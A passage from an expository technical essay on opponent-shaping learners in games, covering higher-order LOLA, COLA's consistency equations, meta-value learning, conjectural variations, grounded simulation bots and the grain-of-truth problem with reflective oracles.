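The first step from x = y = 0.5 shows the same thing. Each agent raises its own variable by 0.040 at order 1 and 0.019 at order 2, as worked out earlier, and by 0.027 at order 3, 0.024 at order 4 and 0.025 in the limit. The error in each agent's forecast of the other falls from 0.040 at order 1 to 0.021 at order 2, 0.009 at order 3 and zero in the limit. Even in the limit, where each agent correctly foresees the other's push, both still push because each expects extra pressure from its side to make the other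 yield somewhat. In this game, better forecasts therefore reduce arrogant behaviour, but even perfect forecasts do not eliminate it.

Higher-order versions of LookAhead, which leaves out shaping, behave quite differently. Willi and colleagues give a formula for the updates at every order. In the Tandem game, each update is a multiple of the naive gradient, so all of them vanish at s = 1. Deeper anticipation therefore doesn't move the rest point, which means the damage comes from trying to influence the other learner.

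Florian Schäfer and Anima Anandkumar proposed competitive gradient descent in 2019 and claimed that expanding it as a series would recover higher-order LOLA. That would have given the limit of higher-order LOLA in closed form, without computing each order in turn. Willi and colleagues later proved that the series recovers higher-order LookAhead instead.

In the α = 0.3 column, LOLA agents push the sum up to 4.75, while order-2 agents stop at 0.719 and earn more than naive learners, not far short of the best possible joint payoff. Each order-2 agent wrongly expects a LOLA agent that will push hard and concede little, so both hold back and both gain. Order-3 agents expect a counterpart that holds back, so they push hard again and do poorly. The even orders keep their advantage over naive learning up to order 6 but lose it at order 8, where the rest point is 1.067. A designer who tested only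 orders 1 and 2 at this rate might wrongly conclude that deeper modelling cures arrogance, because the problem returns at order 3.

### Where the ladder stops converging

The limit is the value of u that the recursion leaves unchanged. A small deviation from it is multiplied at the next order by

1 − √(1 + 8α)

which is always negative, hence the alternation. At α = 0.1 the factor is −0.34 and the orders converge quickly. At α = 0.3 it is −0.84, so each order removes only about a sixth of the remaining error. At α = 3/8 it reaches −1. Above that rate, the orders no longer approach a limit.

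What they do instead depends on α. At α = 0.5, agents at odd orders raise their variables by 1 whatever the sum is, so these orders have no rest point, and Hutter's formula for LOLA diverges at exactly this rate. From order 2 upwards, agents at even orders change their variables by −s. However high the order, an agent of either kind correctly models a counterpart of the other kind but not a copy of itself. The recursion for u is a form of the logistic map, a standard example in chaos theory, and goes through the same stages as α grows. The orders alternate between two rules up to α = 5/8, then cycle among four, then eight, and beyond about 0.70 they can vary without any repeating pattern.

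At α = 1 the steps grow without bound. Willi and colleagues give the order-n step as

hⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + x + y)

At the starting point x = y = 0.5, agents of orders 0 to 3 take steps of 0, 4, 12 and 28. Each agent here expects the other to overcorrect by taking back twice whatever it adds (u = −1), so an agent one order higher takes a step more than twice as large.

The recursion still has a solution above 3/8, and the formula for the limit still describes two agents that model each other correctly. But starting with a naive learner and adding levels of modeling doesn't lead to that solution.

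Whether the orders converge is separate from whether learning converges at a given order. When the agents' real learning rate is also 1, even naive learners overshoot by more each time and never settle. At α = 0.3, learners at every order in the table settle, but in very different places.

Willi and colleagues measured how inconsistent each order of LOLA is. Their consistency loss compares an agent's step with the correct shaping response to a counterpart that takes the same kind of step. For higher-order LOLA, this is the difference between the steps of one order and the next. The losses below are averages over 1,000 random starting points in the Tandem game.

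| Look-ahead rate α | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.009 | 0.000002 |
| 0.3 | 2.61 | 2.05 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 12.81 | 14.05 | 12.35 |
| 1 | 128 | 512 | 131,072 |

The paper labels the middle column as order 3, but the numbers fit order 2. At α = 1, the published formula for the step gives a loss of 512 for order 2 and 2,048 for order 3. The rest of the table also fits the recursion if the losses measure the mismatch before multiplication by α. At α = 0.3, for instance, the expected values are 2.54, 2.09 and 0.59. At α = 0.5, the expected loss is about 13.3 for every order from 1 upwards, so the small differences in that row are sampling noise. As depth increases, the measured losses fall when α is below 3/8, stay flat when it is 0.5 and grow rapidly when it is 1.

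### The same pattern in other games

Willi and colleagues found a threshold in every game they tried, but the rate at which it occurred varied widely between games. The next table gives losses on either side of the threshold, at the lowest and highest orders they measured.

| Game | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | α = 1: from 0.000009 (order 1) to 0.000000004 (order 4) | α = 5: from 0.005 to 0.15 |
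| Chicken | α = 0.01: from 0.0009 to 0.000000006 | α = 0.1: from 12.0 to 73.3 |
| Ultimatum game | α = 0.3: from 0.00003 to 0.00000005 | α = 1.1: from 0.002 to 0.01 |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | α = 0.03: from 0.002 to 0.00000009 | α = 1: 381 at order 4 |

(In the ultimatum game, one player proposes an even or an uneven split of $10 and the other can reject the uneven one, leaving both with nothing.)

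Results from the prisoner's dilemma give little support to the hope that greater depth will improve on LOLA. At α = 0.03 the higher orders converge, but the learners defect. So do all the other methods that Willi and colleagues tried at that rate, because shaping this weak doesn't pull the learners away from mutual defection. At α = 1, where first-order LOLA finds tit-for-tat, the higher orders diverge and the agents do badly. LOLA's known success in this game therefore occurs where adding orders makes the agents' models of each other worse. Willi and colleagues report only these two rates for the prisoner's dilemma, so there might be rates between them at which the higher orders converge and the agents cooperate.

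A high consistency loss doesn't guarantee a bad outcome. In chicken, where a crash gives each player a payoff of −100, order-4 learners swerved reliably at high look-ahead rates even though their updates varied widely between starting points. Exact LOLA also swerved, but the approximate version crashed. Chicken was the only game where Willi and colleagues saw the two versions learn different behaviour. In matching pennies at α = 10, update rules with lower consistency losses tended to produce payoffs that varied less during training.

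### Small assumed steps, and what counts as small

Only the product of α and the payoffs enters the recursion, so doubling every payoff halves the threshold. This is one reason to expect a low threshold in a game like chicken, where one payoff is a hundred times as large as the others.

The threshold for α below which the orders converge depends on the coupling between the agents, meaning how much one agent's gradient changes when the other's parameter changes by one unit. Two further games from the paper by Willi and colleagues allow an exact check. In the Hamiltonian game, the payoffs are −xy and xy, the coupling is 1, and the threshold is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The Balduzzi game has ten times the coupling and a small penalty for large values of one's own parameter, and its threshold is a tenth as high, about 0.07. In the Tandem game, the coupling is 2 and the threshold is 0.375. Near its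 equilibrium, matching pennies resembles the Hamiltonian game with a coupling of ¼, so the threshold there is about 2.8, which is consistent with the losses measured at α = 1 and α = 5.

In all four games, the ladder holds as long as α times the coupling stays below roughly 0.7, though this figure may not carry over to less simple games. Willi and colleagues put the thresholds lower, at around 0.02 in the Balduzzi game and between 0.1 and 0.4 in the Hamiltonian game. But their measured losses in the Balduzzi game still fall with depth at 0.05, which is above their threshold. Some figures in their table for the Hamiltonian game are so close to those for the Tandem game that they may have been copied by mistake.

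The same product also determines when first-order shapers interfere with each other, even if they share a goal. *Coordinating Fully-Cooperative Agents Using Hierarchical Learning Anticipation* (2023) studies two learners with a shared payoff, where g is the strength of their interaction and η is the assumed learning rate. LookAhead pairs can miscoordinate once g exceeds 1/(2η), and LOLA pairs once it exceeds 1/(4η), half that strength. The paper attributes the difference to LOLA agents constantly underestimating each other, since each tries to steer a counterpart that isn't following. It proposes telling the agents each other's order of reasoning and having them follow the resulting plan. This is reasonable for a team, but the paper acknowledges that self-interested agents would naturally keep their order to themselves.

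When the assumed steps are small, successive orders of modelling converge, but the orders after the first change little. In the Tandem game at α = 0.01, naive learners stop at s = 1, LOLA learners at 1.0208 and learners at the limit at 1.0196, so all the later orders together adjust LOLA's result by only about 0.001. At α = 0.1 the adjustment is large enough to matter, and by 0.375 the orders no longer converge. Deeper modelling is therefore worthwhile only in a middle range, where the assumed steps are large enough to make LOLA's forecast badly wrong but small enough for the corrections to shrink.

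Competing designers may have little reason to keep look-ahead rates small. Hutter suggests that large rates could be especially relevant in competitive settings, where each side tries to outwit the other. If both sides choose large rates, an agent can keep adding orders of modeling without getting any closer to predicting a counterpart that does the same.

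## If each learner is right about the other, is the problem solved?

Adding orders is a slow way to reach correct mutual prediction, and it fails above a certain look-ahead rate. For COLA (Consistent LOLA), Willi and colleagues instead wrote down the conditions that two correct predictors must meet, then searched directly for update rules that meet them.

### Two equations in place of a ladder

An update rule here is a function that takes both agents' current parameters and returns one agent's next step. Willi and colleagues call a pair of rules, f₁ and f₂, consistent if these equations hold for every θ₁ and θ₂:

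f₁(θ₁, θ₂) = α ∇₁ [V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂(θ₁, θ₂))]

f₂(θ₁, θ₂) = α ∇₂ [V₂(θ₁ + f₁(θ₁, θ₂), θ₂)]

Each line is the LOLA calculation with the other agent's real step in place of the naive one. Agent 1 still differentiates through f₂, so it still tries to shape agent 2.

Substituting the rules of one order into the right-hand sides gives the rules of the next. If the steps and their derivatives converge, substituting again leaves the limit unchanged, so the limit is a consistent pair. But a consistent pair can also exist where the orders diverge.

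COLA represents each rule by a small neural network. Training draws random values of θ₁ and θ₂, measures the gap between the two sides of each equation, and adjusts both networks to reduce it. For the simplest games, each network had one hidden layer of eight units and trained for 120,000 steps. The finished networks supply the updates for two agents learning the game. Measuring the gap requires first derivatives, and adjusting the networks requires differentiating once more, so COLA needs only second derivatives. In the Tandem game at α = 1, order-6 learners have a consistency loss of 131,072, while COLA's loss is about 0.00000000000003.

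*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists COLA among the methods that need the opponent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. A COLA training run also produces both agents' rules together, so two rival owners who each ran it privately would predict each other correctly only if their runs produced the same pair of rules.

### More than one way to be right

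They might not, because the equations can have several solutions. Willi and colleagues give two for the Tandem game at α = 1, in both of which the agents follow the same rule. With s = x + y, the rules are

steep rule: f₁ = f₂ = −2(s + 1)

gentle rule: f₁ = f₂ = −(s − 2)/2

If agent 2 follows the steep rule, agent 1 expects the sum to become s − 2(s + 1), or −(s + 2). Agent 1 therefore maximises −(s + 2)² + 2x, whose slope is −2(s + 1), which is the steep rule again. The same check works for the gentle rule.

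Both agents move at once, so s changes by twice the step. Under the steep rule, each step moves s to the other side of −1 and triples its distance from −1. Under the gentle rule, s jumps to 2 and stays there. In the table, both pairs start at x = y = 0.5.

| Step | Steep rule: s | Payoff to each | Gentle rule: s | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −7 | −56 | 2 | −2 |
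| 2 | 17 | −272 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | −55 | −3,080 | 2 | −2 |

Every agent in this table correctly predicts the other's next step. The steep pair fails because each agent correctly expects the other to overcorrect, and overcorrects in response. The paper's general formula gives one steep and one gentle solution at every look-ahead rate. If the agents actually learn at the rate α, the gentle pair always settles, and the steep pair diverges unless it starts exactly at its rest point.

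Above α = 3/8, where successive orders stop converging, the Tandem game also has consistent pairs in which the two agents follow different rules. Willi and colleagues don't discuss these, but substitution into the equations confirms them. At α = ½, the two rules between which the orders alternate form one such pair:

f₁ = 1 and f₂ = −(x + y)

Agent 1 raises x by 1 at each step whatever happens, and agent 2 lowers y to make room. From x = y = 0.5, their payoffs go to 2 and −2, then to 4 and −4, and keep moving apart at the same rate. Agent 2 keeps yielding because it correctly expects agent 1 to push regardless, and agent 1 keeps pushing because it correctly expects agent 2 to yield. Their predictions would be just as consistent if the roles were reversed, so two owners who both wanted their agents to predict correctly could still disagree about which agent should yield.

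In practice, COLA tends to find much the same solution each time. Over five training runs in the Tandem game and matching pennies, the average cosine similarity between the learned updates was between 0.97 and 1.00, where 1 means they point in the same direction. COLA agents also settle in the Tandem game at α = 1, so training evidently didn't find the steep rule. The equations don't single out either rule, so the result presumably depends on how the networks learn.

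### Why agents with correct forecasts still push

Letcher and colleagues had suggested that LOLA leaves stable fixed points because it makes a false assumption about its counterpart. If so, consistent rules should preserve these points, but Willi and colleagues proved that they don't always do so. The steep and gentle rules both move agents off every point on the line x + y = 1.

At any rate α, not just α = 1, a consistent pair of linear rules can preserve at most one of the fixed points. Suppose a pair preserved two different points on the line. Agent 2's rule would then have to be a multiple of s − 1, say f₂ = k(s − 1). On the line, agent 1's own gradient is zero and the correct shaping response is −2αk, which must also be zero if the points are to be preserved. That requires k = 0, so agent 2 would never move, which isn't a correct response in this game.

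True beliefs can therefore lead to arrogant behaviour too. As at the limit of the ladder, an agent will push if it correctly believes that the other will partly give way.

Competitive gradient descent (CGD), the 2019 method of Schäfer and Anandkumar, shows what happens when correct forecasts come without shaping. Its two steps solve

Δθ₁ = α [∇₁V₁ + (∇₁∇₂V₁) Δθ₂]

Δθ₂ = α [∇₂V₂ + (∇₂∇₁V₂) Δθ₁]

Each agent allows for the other's actual step but treats it as given, so neither tries to influence it. These steps are the Nash equilibrium of a simplified local version of the game. In the Tandem game, each agent moves by

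2α(1 − s)/(1 + 2α)

Each agent predicts this step exactly, and the step is zero everywhere on the line s = 1. CGD agents therefore stop there with a joint payoff of 0, while consistent shapers that settle end with a joint payoff of −4α.

Willi and colleagues used the same game, Tandem, to prove that CGD is not the limit of higher-order LOLA. That limit would satisfy the consistency equations, but CGD fails them at almost every point in the game, because a shaper that expected its counterpart to take CGD's step would take a different step itself.

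In the iterated prisoner's dilemma at α = 1, LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat, while CGD agents end in mutual defection. LOLA's shaping term, which CGD lacks, disrupts the fixed points of the Tandem game, but it also gives LOLA agents an incentive to reciprocate.

### What consistency does deliver

The clearest benefit is stable learning at high look-ahead rates. In the Hamiltonian game, where the payoffs are −xy and xy, naive learners spiral away from the equilibrium at x = y = 0. Willi and colleagues proved that at any α above 1, so do LOLA learners and learners using Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), the corrected version of LOLA that Letcher and colleagues proposed. The game has exactly one pair of consistent linear rules, and it brings the agents closer to equilibrium at every rate. Each step multiplies the squared distance by

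1 − α²(3 + 4α²)/(1 + 2α²)²

The distance therefore shrinks by about 1.5% per step at α = 0.1 and by 53% at α = 1. In this game, the consistent step is the LOLA step divided by 1 + 2α². LOLA's step is in the right direction but too large, and a designer could get the same result by lowering LOLA's learning rate without changing its look-ahead rate. Experiments on matching pennies show a similar pattern. At α = 10, most LOLA and SOS runs failed to converge, while COLA converged faster than it did at lower rates.

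COLA also changed how the players split $10 in the ultimatum game. The proposer can offer an even split or an uneven one that gives the proposer $8 and the responder $2. A naive responder learns to accept the uneven offer, because $2 is better than nothing. But if the responder accepts it less than five-eighths of the time, the proposer earns more by offering the even split. At low look-ahead rates, every method that Willi and colleagues tested ended in the uneven split. At a high rate, only COLA reached the even split consistently. Willi and colleagues consider this outcome socially desirable. It is more equal, but the players share $10 either way. The responder gains $3 and the proposer loses $3, so the proposer's owner would have no reason to choose COLA.

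The result in the iterated prisoner's dilemma is harder to interpret. At α = 1, COLA agents came close to the best possible total payoff, using a strategy that resembled a noisy tit-for-tat. Their consistency loss was 1.06, far below order-4 LOLA's 381 but much higher than COLA's losses in simpler games. At α = 0.03, where the agents defected, COLA's loss of 0.16 was higher than ordinary LOLA's 0.002. Since the rules learned at α = 1 only roughly satisfy the equations, consistency may not fully explain their good payoffs.

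Cooperation doesn't depend on explicit prediction either. Lee and colleagues trained a network to discover an update rule that uses only an agent's own experience and payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents using this rule cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds, although the rule doesn't read the other agent's policy or parameters. (During training in self-play, each agent received credit for the average of both payoffs, which gave the rule a reason to cooperate that rival owners wouldn't normally share.)

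### The same idea in economics

Long before machine-learning researchers did, economists asked what happens when agents correctly predict each other. A conjectural variation is a firm's belief about how its rival will respond if the firm changes its output. *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium* (Calderone, Chasnov and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to work by Bowley in 1924 and Frisch in 1933, and describes its use in models of oligopoly and electricity markets. The conjectures are consistent if each firm's belief matches how the other would respond. The paper compares this to a Stackelberg game in which both players act as leader.

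The two-firm market from the example by Kolumbus and Nisan (price 1 minus total output, unit cost ½) shows how this can hurt both sides. Firms that take each other's output as fixed earn 1/36 each. Now let each firm believe that its rival will cut output by r for every extra unit that it makes itself. Firm 1's best output is then

q₁ = (½ − q₂)/(2 − r)

so firm 1 really cuts its output by 1/(2 − r) for every extra unit that firm 2 makes. If both firms start from r = 0 and keep revising r to match the rival's real response, it rises to ½, then ⅔, then ¾, and approaches 1. Profits per firm fall from 0.028 to 0.020 to 0.015, and approach zero. At r = 1 the conjectures are consistent, the price equals the cost, and neither firm earns anything. Each firm expands because it expects the other to make room, and the more accurate this expectation becomes, the less both earn. (The end point is a borderline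 case, since each firm's profit there no longer depends on its own output.)

Calderone and colleagues study players with quadratic costs who make straight-line conjectures and revise them in this way. Even in these simple games, a consistent equilibrium may not exist. When each player controls a single number, there are in general two candidate solutions, and the revised conjectures move toward one and away from the other. With more dimensions there can be many candidates, but usually only one is stable. In their numerical example, the players start at the Nash equilibrium and reach the stable solution, but their predictions are wrong until they get there.

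These results don't carry over directly to COLA, because a conjectural variation describes the other player's full response, while a consistent update rule describes a single learning step. In the Tandem game, if the riders responded fully, each would completely cancel any push by the other. Each would then always gain by pushing harder, and no linear conjectures could be consistent. With learning steps, each rider can give way to only part of a push, and the gentle solution exists at every rate.

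### Existence, and what the equations leave out

In 2022, Willi and colleagues left open whether the consistency equations have a solution in general games. A search turned up no later proof, but a simple example rules out a smooth solution in every game at every rate. Let both players receive the payoff xy, and let p be the amount by which agent 1's step changes when x rises by one unit. For linear rules, the equations require

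p = 2α²(1 + p)

At α = 1/√2 this becomes p = 1 + p, which has no solution. Smooth curved rules fail too, because their slopes at x = y = 0 must satisfy the same equation. The failure occurs at only one rate in this game, so it doesn't show that such cases are common.

Even in a consistent pair, each agent ignores its own next step. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023) point out in *Meta-Value Learning* that agent 1 evaluates its payoff at θ₁, as though it were going to stay there, when it is about to move. They write down a stricter condition in which every agent also accounts for its own next step. Meeting this condition makes little difference in the Tandem game. At α = 0.1, linear rules that meet it settle at s = 1.153 instead of 1.171, and their joint payoff of −0.35 is still worse than the naive learners' 0.

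Cooijmans and colleagues also lengthen the horizon. An agent can be right about the next learning step and still ignore the later harm from its push. In their method, an agent learns to estimate the discounted sum of its payoffs over all future learning steps, and adjusts itself to increase that estimate. In a toy game, learners that looked far enough ahead reached an efficient outcome from any starting point, meaning one in which neither could gain without the other losing.

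## Can the regress be cut short, and can two learners ever predict each other?

COLA stops the regress of mutual anticipation by searching for a pair of update rules under which each agent correctly predicts the other's next step. An agent can also stop the regress by sometimes acting without consulting its model of the other, by valuing the whole future course of joint learning, or by holding beliefs about every program the other might be running and revising them during play. In the 1990s, game theorists found obstacles to mutual prediction that any such method has to get around.

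### Acting without looking

The regress arises, for example, when two programs each simulate the other before choosing a move. The first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever produces an answer. In 2019, Oesterheld described the ε-grounded fair bot, a program for the single-round prisoner's dilemma that escapes this loop. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent would play against it and makes the same move.

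Hutter generalises this program. Let p₁ be the probability that agent 1 simulates agent 2, and let v₁ be its probabilities of taking each action when it doesn't. A matrix M₁ lists its response to each action it might see in the simulation. Agent 2 has p₂, v₂ and M₂, and neither agent may simulate with a probability above 1 − ε. Agent 1's overall action probabilities are then

w₁ = (1 − p₁)v₁ + p₁(1 − p₂)M₁v₂ + p₁p₂(1 − p₁)M₁M₂v₁ + …

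In the first term, agent 1 acts without looking. In the second, it simulates agent 2, and the simulated agent 2 acts without looking. The third goes one level deeper, and so on. Every two levels multiply a term by p₁p₂M₁M₂. The matrices only turn one set of probabilities into another, so they can't make the terms grow, and p₁p₂ is at most (1 − ε)², which is below 1. The series therefore converges like any geometric series, and its sum is

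w₁ = (I − p₁p₂M₁M₂)⁻¹ [(1 − p₁)v₁ + p₁(1 − p₂)M₁v₂]

where I is the identity matrix. The resulting probabilities add up to 1, so the chance that the simulation never ends is zero.

When two fair bots with ε = 0.1 play each other, the chain has a 10% chance of stopping at each level, so it runs to ten levels on average, counting the agent that started it. About one chain in 200 goes beyond 50 levels. The last agent in the chain cooperates and every agent above it copies that, so both bots always cooperate. In Hutter's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 30 for mutual cooperation and 10 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 40 and the other gets 0. Against the bot, an unconditional cooperator gets 30 and an unconditional defector gets 13 on average. The bot averages 9 against the defector, one less than it would get by always defecting.

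How agents act without simulating each other matters a great deal, even if they rarely skip the simulation. Suppose both copy what they simulate, but one cooperates and the other defects when acting without a simulation. If each skips the simulation with probability ε = 0.1, the first cooperates 53% of the time and the second 47%. Both figures approach 50% as ε shrinks.

Hutter set ε to 0.001 and let agents learn all of these probabilities, updating after every single-round game. Pairs of LOLA agents learned policies resembling the fair bot, and after 1,000 steps the two agents averaged 29.2 and 28.7. Naive learners ended in mutual defection, and even those that started close to the fair bot began to cooperate less after a few hundred steps. Against an opponent that is almost a fair bot, cooperating unconditionally scores slightly higher than copying because it never triggers retaliation.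 A naive learner therefore drifts towards unconditional cooperation, which gives its opponent a reason to defect. LOLA's shaping term works against this drift.

Grounding determines how each agent predicts the other's action in a given round, but not how it predicts the other's learning between rounds. For that, each of Hutter's LOLA agents still assumes a naive counterpart.

### Valuing the whole course of learning

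Cooijmans and colleagues deal with learning directly. They call the long-run payoff that their agents learn to estimate the meta-value. Write x for both agents' parameters together, V₁(x) for agent 1's current payoff, and W₁(x) for its meta-value. If both agents climb their own meta-values,

W₁(x) = V₁(x) + γW₁(x′), with x′ = x + α∇W(x)

Here ∇W(x) combines the two agents' gradients, each taken with respect to that agent's own parameters, and γ is the discount factor. The predicted steps are the steps the agents actually take, so neither agent assumes the other is one order below it. When γ is small, W₁(x) is roughly V₁(x) + γV₁(x + α∇V(x)), which is the current payoff plus the discounted payoff after both agents take a naive step. Terms with higher powers of γ account for later steps and the agents' responses to them.

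Because W₁ appears on both sides of the equation, it has to be learned. A neural network estimates it. The two agents go through a simulated run of learning, and training adjusts the network so that its estimate at each step matches the payoff plus the discounted estimate at the next step. The network outputs a single number, whereas COLA's networks output whole updates and M-FOS outputs a new policy.

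A longer horizon doesn't make shapers less arrogant in every game. In the Tandem game, the equation can be solved exactly. At α = 0.1, learners with γ = 0.5 settle at x + y = 1.23 with a joint payoff of −0.58, and learners with γ = 0.9 settle at 3.30 with a joint payoff of −15.1. Naive learners get 0. If agent 1 raises x by 1, both agents lower their forces by equal amounts until the sum returns to its resting value, which leaves x half a unit higher and y half a unit lower. The loss from the push soon fades, but agent 1's larger share of the sum is permanent, so patient agents push harder. When both push, neither gains a larger share and both lose payoff. The equation can also have more than one solution, as COLA's equations can. At γ = 0.9, learners using a second pair of rules settle at x + y = 9.7.

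The regress also returns one level up. Agent 2's steps depend on its estimate of its own meta-value, which changes during training. Agent 1 fits its own estimate to the steps it currently sees agent 2 take, in effect treating agent 2's estimate as fixed, much as a naive learner treats θ₂. A more sophisticated agent could predict how agent 2's estimate will change and act to steer it. It would need to learn a value function over agent 2's estimates, and a third agent could then try to shape that function.

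Cooijmans and colleagues relate their method to independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns the value of its own actions while the others do the same. There is no general proof that independent Q-learning converges when the agents' interests differ, although the paper reports that it usually does in practice. For opponents whose learning rules are unknown, the paper also gives a version that fits the meta-value to their observed steps. This version works best if the opponent's rule stays fixed long enough to be learned, but a rival using the same method would keep changing its rule.

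### Learning a stranger's strategy from play

Bayesian players don't need to assume a particular learning rule. Each starts by assigning probabilities to the strategies the other might be using, then updates them by Bayes's rule after every round. A strategy here specifies a response to every possible history of play, so it already includes how a player learns.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that such players can learn to predict each other. In their setting, players repeat a game forever, see each other's moves, know their own payoffs, and play a best response to their beliefs. The crucial condition is that each belief contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent is really using. The players then come to predict future play accurately, and their play approaches a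 Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. That equilibrium may be a bad one, such as mutual defection in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Sandroni and Werlang, in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, showed that the same condition doesn't guarantee approximate equilibrium play in long but finite games.

The condition is hard to satisfy. A player's best response depends on its beliefs about the other player, whose own beliefs must give that response some probability. One small class of strategies works in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Each player cooperates until a chosen round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. If a player expects its opponent to start defecting at round 50, its best response may be to start at round 49, which is also in the class. But players who consider only these strategies have no way to model tit-for-tat.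 The grain of truth problem is to find a class of strategies that is broad enough to be plausible and still contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

The class can't contain every strategy. Nachbar (1996) points out in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that for any forecasting method, there is an opponent who always does whatever the method considers less likely. With two actions, the forecast is off by at least ½ in every round.

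### Why accurate forecasts and best responses conflict

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997), the published version of that paper, shows that a broad class of reasonable beliefs has the same problem. Each player has a set of ordinary strategies, such as all those that remember only the last few rounds or all those that a finite program can describe. The set has to be neutral, which rules out building the equilibrium into the beliefs in advance. It can't depend on the payoffs, it must treat the players and their actions alike, and it must contain simple variations on each of its strategies, such as the same strategy with two actions swapped. For every strategy in the set that randomises, the set must also contain a deterministic strategy that only picks actions the randomising one might pick.

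The theorem covers discounted repeated games in which no player has a weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that does at least as well as any alternative whatever the opponent does. If the players in such a game are impatient enough, no beliefs can satisfy two requirements at once. The players must learn to predict each other whenever both use ordinary strategies, and each must have a best response that is itself ordinary. In matching pennies and some other games, the theorem holds however patient the players are.

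The reason is clearest in matching pennies. Suppose the player who wants the coins to match follows a deterministic program from the ordinary set. Another program can compute what the first will play and show the other side. This takes only a trivial change to the first program, so the set must contain the second program too. Against this opponent, the first player loses every round. If it learned to predict the opponent, it could stop losing by showing the matching side. So either it can't learn to predict this opponent, or its own program wasn't a best response.

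Randomising doesn't help. If a random strategy is a best response to some belief, so is every deterministic strategy that only picks actions the random one might pick, and the set contains at least one of those. A player whose beliefs cover all programs of limited complexity therefore needs a program more complex than any of them to make full use of its forecasts. Nachbar claims only that caution and optimisation can't guarantee successful prediction, not that prediction must fail in practice. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extends the result.

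Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, reach a stronger conclusion from different assumptions. They assume that each player's payoffs include small random amounts, drawn once from a continuous range before play begins and known only to that player. They also assume that each player always chooses exactly the best action given its forecasts. They place no limits on the players' beliefs, learning methods or patience.

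Consider matching pennies again, with players who care only about the current round. If both players choose a side for certain and both forecasts are close to correct, the one who expects to lose will switch. Both can therefore forecast accurately only if at least one of them randomises, and a strict optimiser randomises only when it expects exactly the same payoff from both actions. Suppose the matching player gets 1.02 when both coins show heads, 1 when both show tails, and 0 otherwise. It is indifferent only if it thinks the other will show heads with probability 1/2.02, or about 0.495. After ten rounds there are about a million possible histories, so it could be making at most about a million different forecasts. Since the extra 0.02 was drawn from a continuous range, the chance that any of those forecasts exactly equals the required probability is zero.

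Foster and Young extend the argument to patient players. In games of this kind, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium. They state in the published abstract that the forecasts are substantially wrong in a positive fraction of periods. An outside observer may still see regular patterns. If both players in matching pennies best-respond to the other's past frequencies, they will show heads and tails about as often over the long run as they would in equilibrium, even though neither can forecast the next move.

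Grounded simulation escapes both results because its agents don't choose an exact best response to their forecasts and can inspect each other's strategies. Suppose that in matching pennies agent 1 copies the move it simulates, agent 2 plays the opposite, and both show heads when they don't look. At ε = 0.1, agent 1 shows heads 55.2% of the time and agent 2 50.3%, and each samples the other's move with its true probability. A strict optimiser in agent 1's position would always show heads, because agent 2 is slightly more likely to show heads than tails. But agent 2 would discover this by simulation and show tails 90% of the time. The simulating agents don't have to be exactly indifferent between heads and tails, so small changes in the payoffs don't matter. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* also relaxes exact optimisation, for players who see only each other's moves. They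 keep a hypothesis about their opponents, replace it when it fails a test against recent play, and choose almost-best responses.

Meta-value learners give up more of the cautious beliefs that Nachbar wanted. In the self-consistent version, each agent assumes the other tries to increase its own meta-value, and neither considers a rival that does the opposite. They also observe each other's parameters instead of inferring them from moves, and they take small steps that increase their meta-value instead of choosing exact best responses. The impossibility theorems therefore don't apply to them, but neither does Kalai and Lehrer's convergence guarantee.

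### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

The third approach keeps exact optimisation and a broad range of possible opponents. It relies on the reflective oracle, a mathematical device that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) introduced in *Reflective Oracles*. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, on a given input, will produce a certain output with probability above p. The program being queried about may also use the oracle. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and it may return a random answer if the probability is exactly p.

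An oracle that can answer at random can handle questions that would otherwise be paradoxical. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program is more likely than not to output heads, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs heads with probability exactly ½, which is the one case where the oracle may answer at random. The same mechanism lets an optimising player randomise. The player queries the oracle on which of two actions is worth more to it, and when they are worth exactly the same, the oracle's random answer determines which action the player takes.

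Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used reflective oracles to build a class of environments that contains the Bayesian agents who reason about that class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, argue that the earlier paper didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. (This is Marcus Hutter, not the Adrian Hutter who studied transparent opponents.) Their class contains every strategy a randomised program can carry out with access to one shared reflective oracle. This includes every computable strategy and a best response to any reasonable belief about the class. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players whose beliefs cover the whole class satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, so their play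 approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future come close to playing heads and tails with equal probability.

When the players don't know the game, ordinary Bayesian learning can fail, because a player may consider exploration too dangerous and never discover its mistake. Wyeth and colleagues instead use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, plays the best response to it for a while, and then picks again. In any computable game, the probability that each player is choosing an almost-best response approaches one as play continues, even if the players don't initially know that the others exist.

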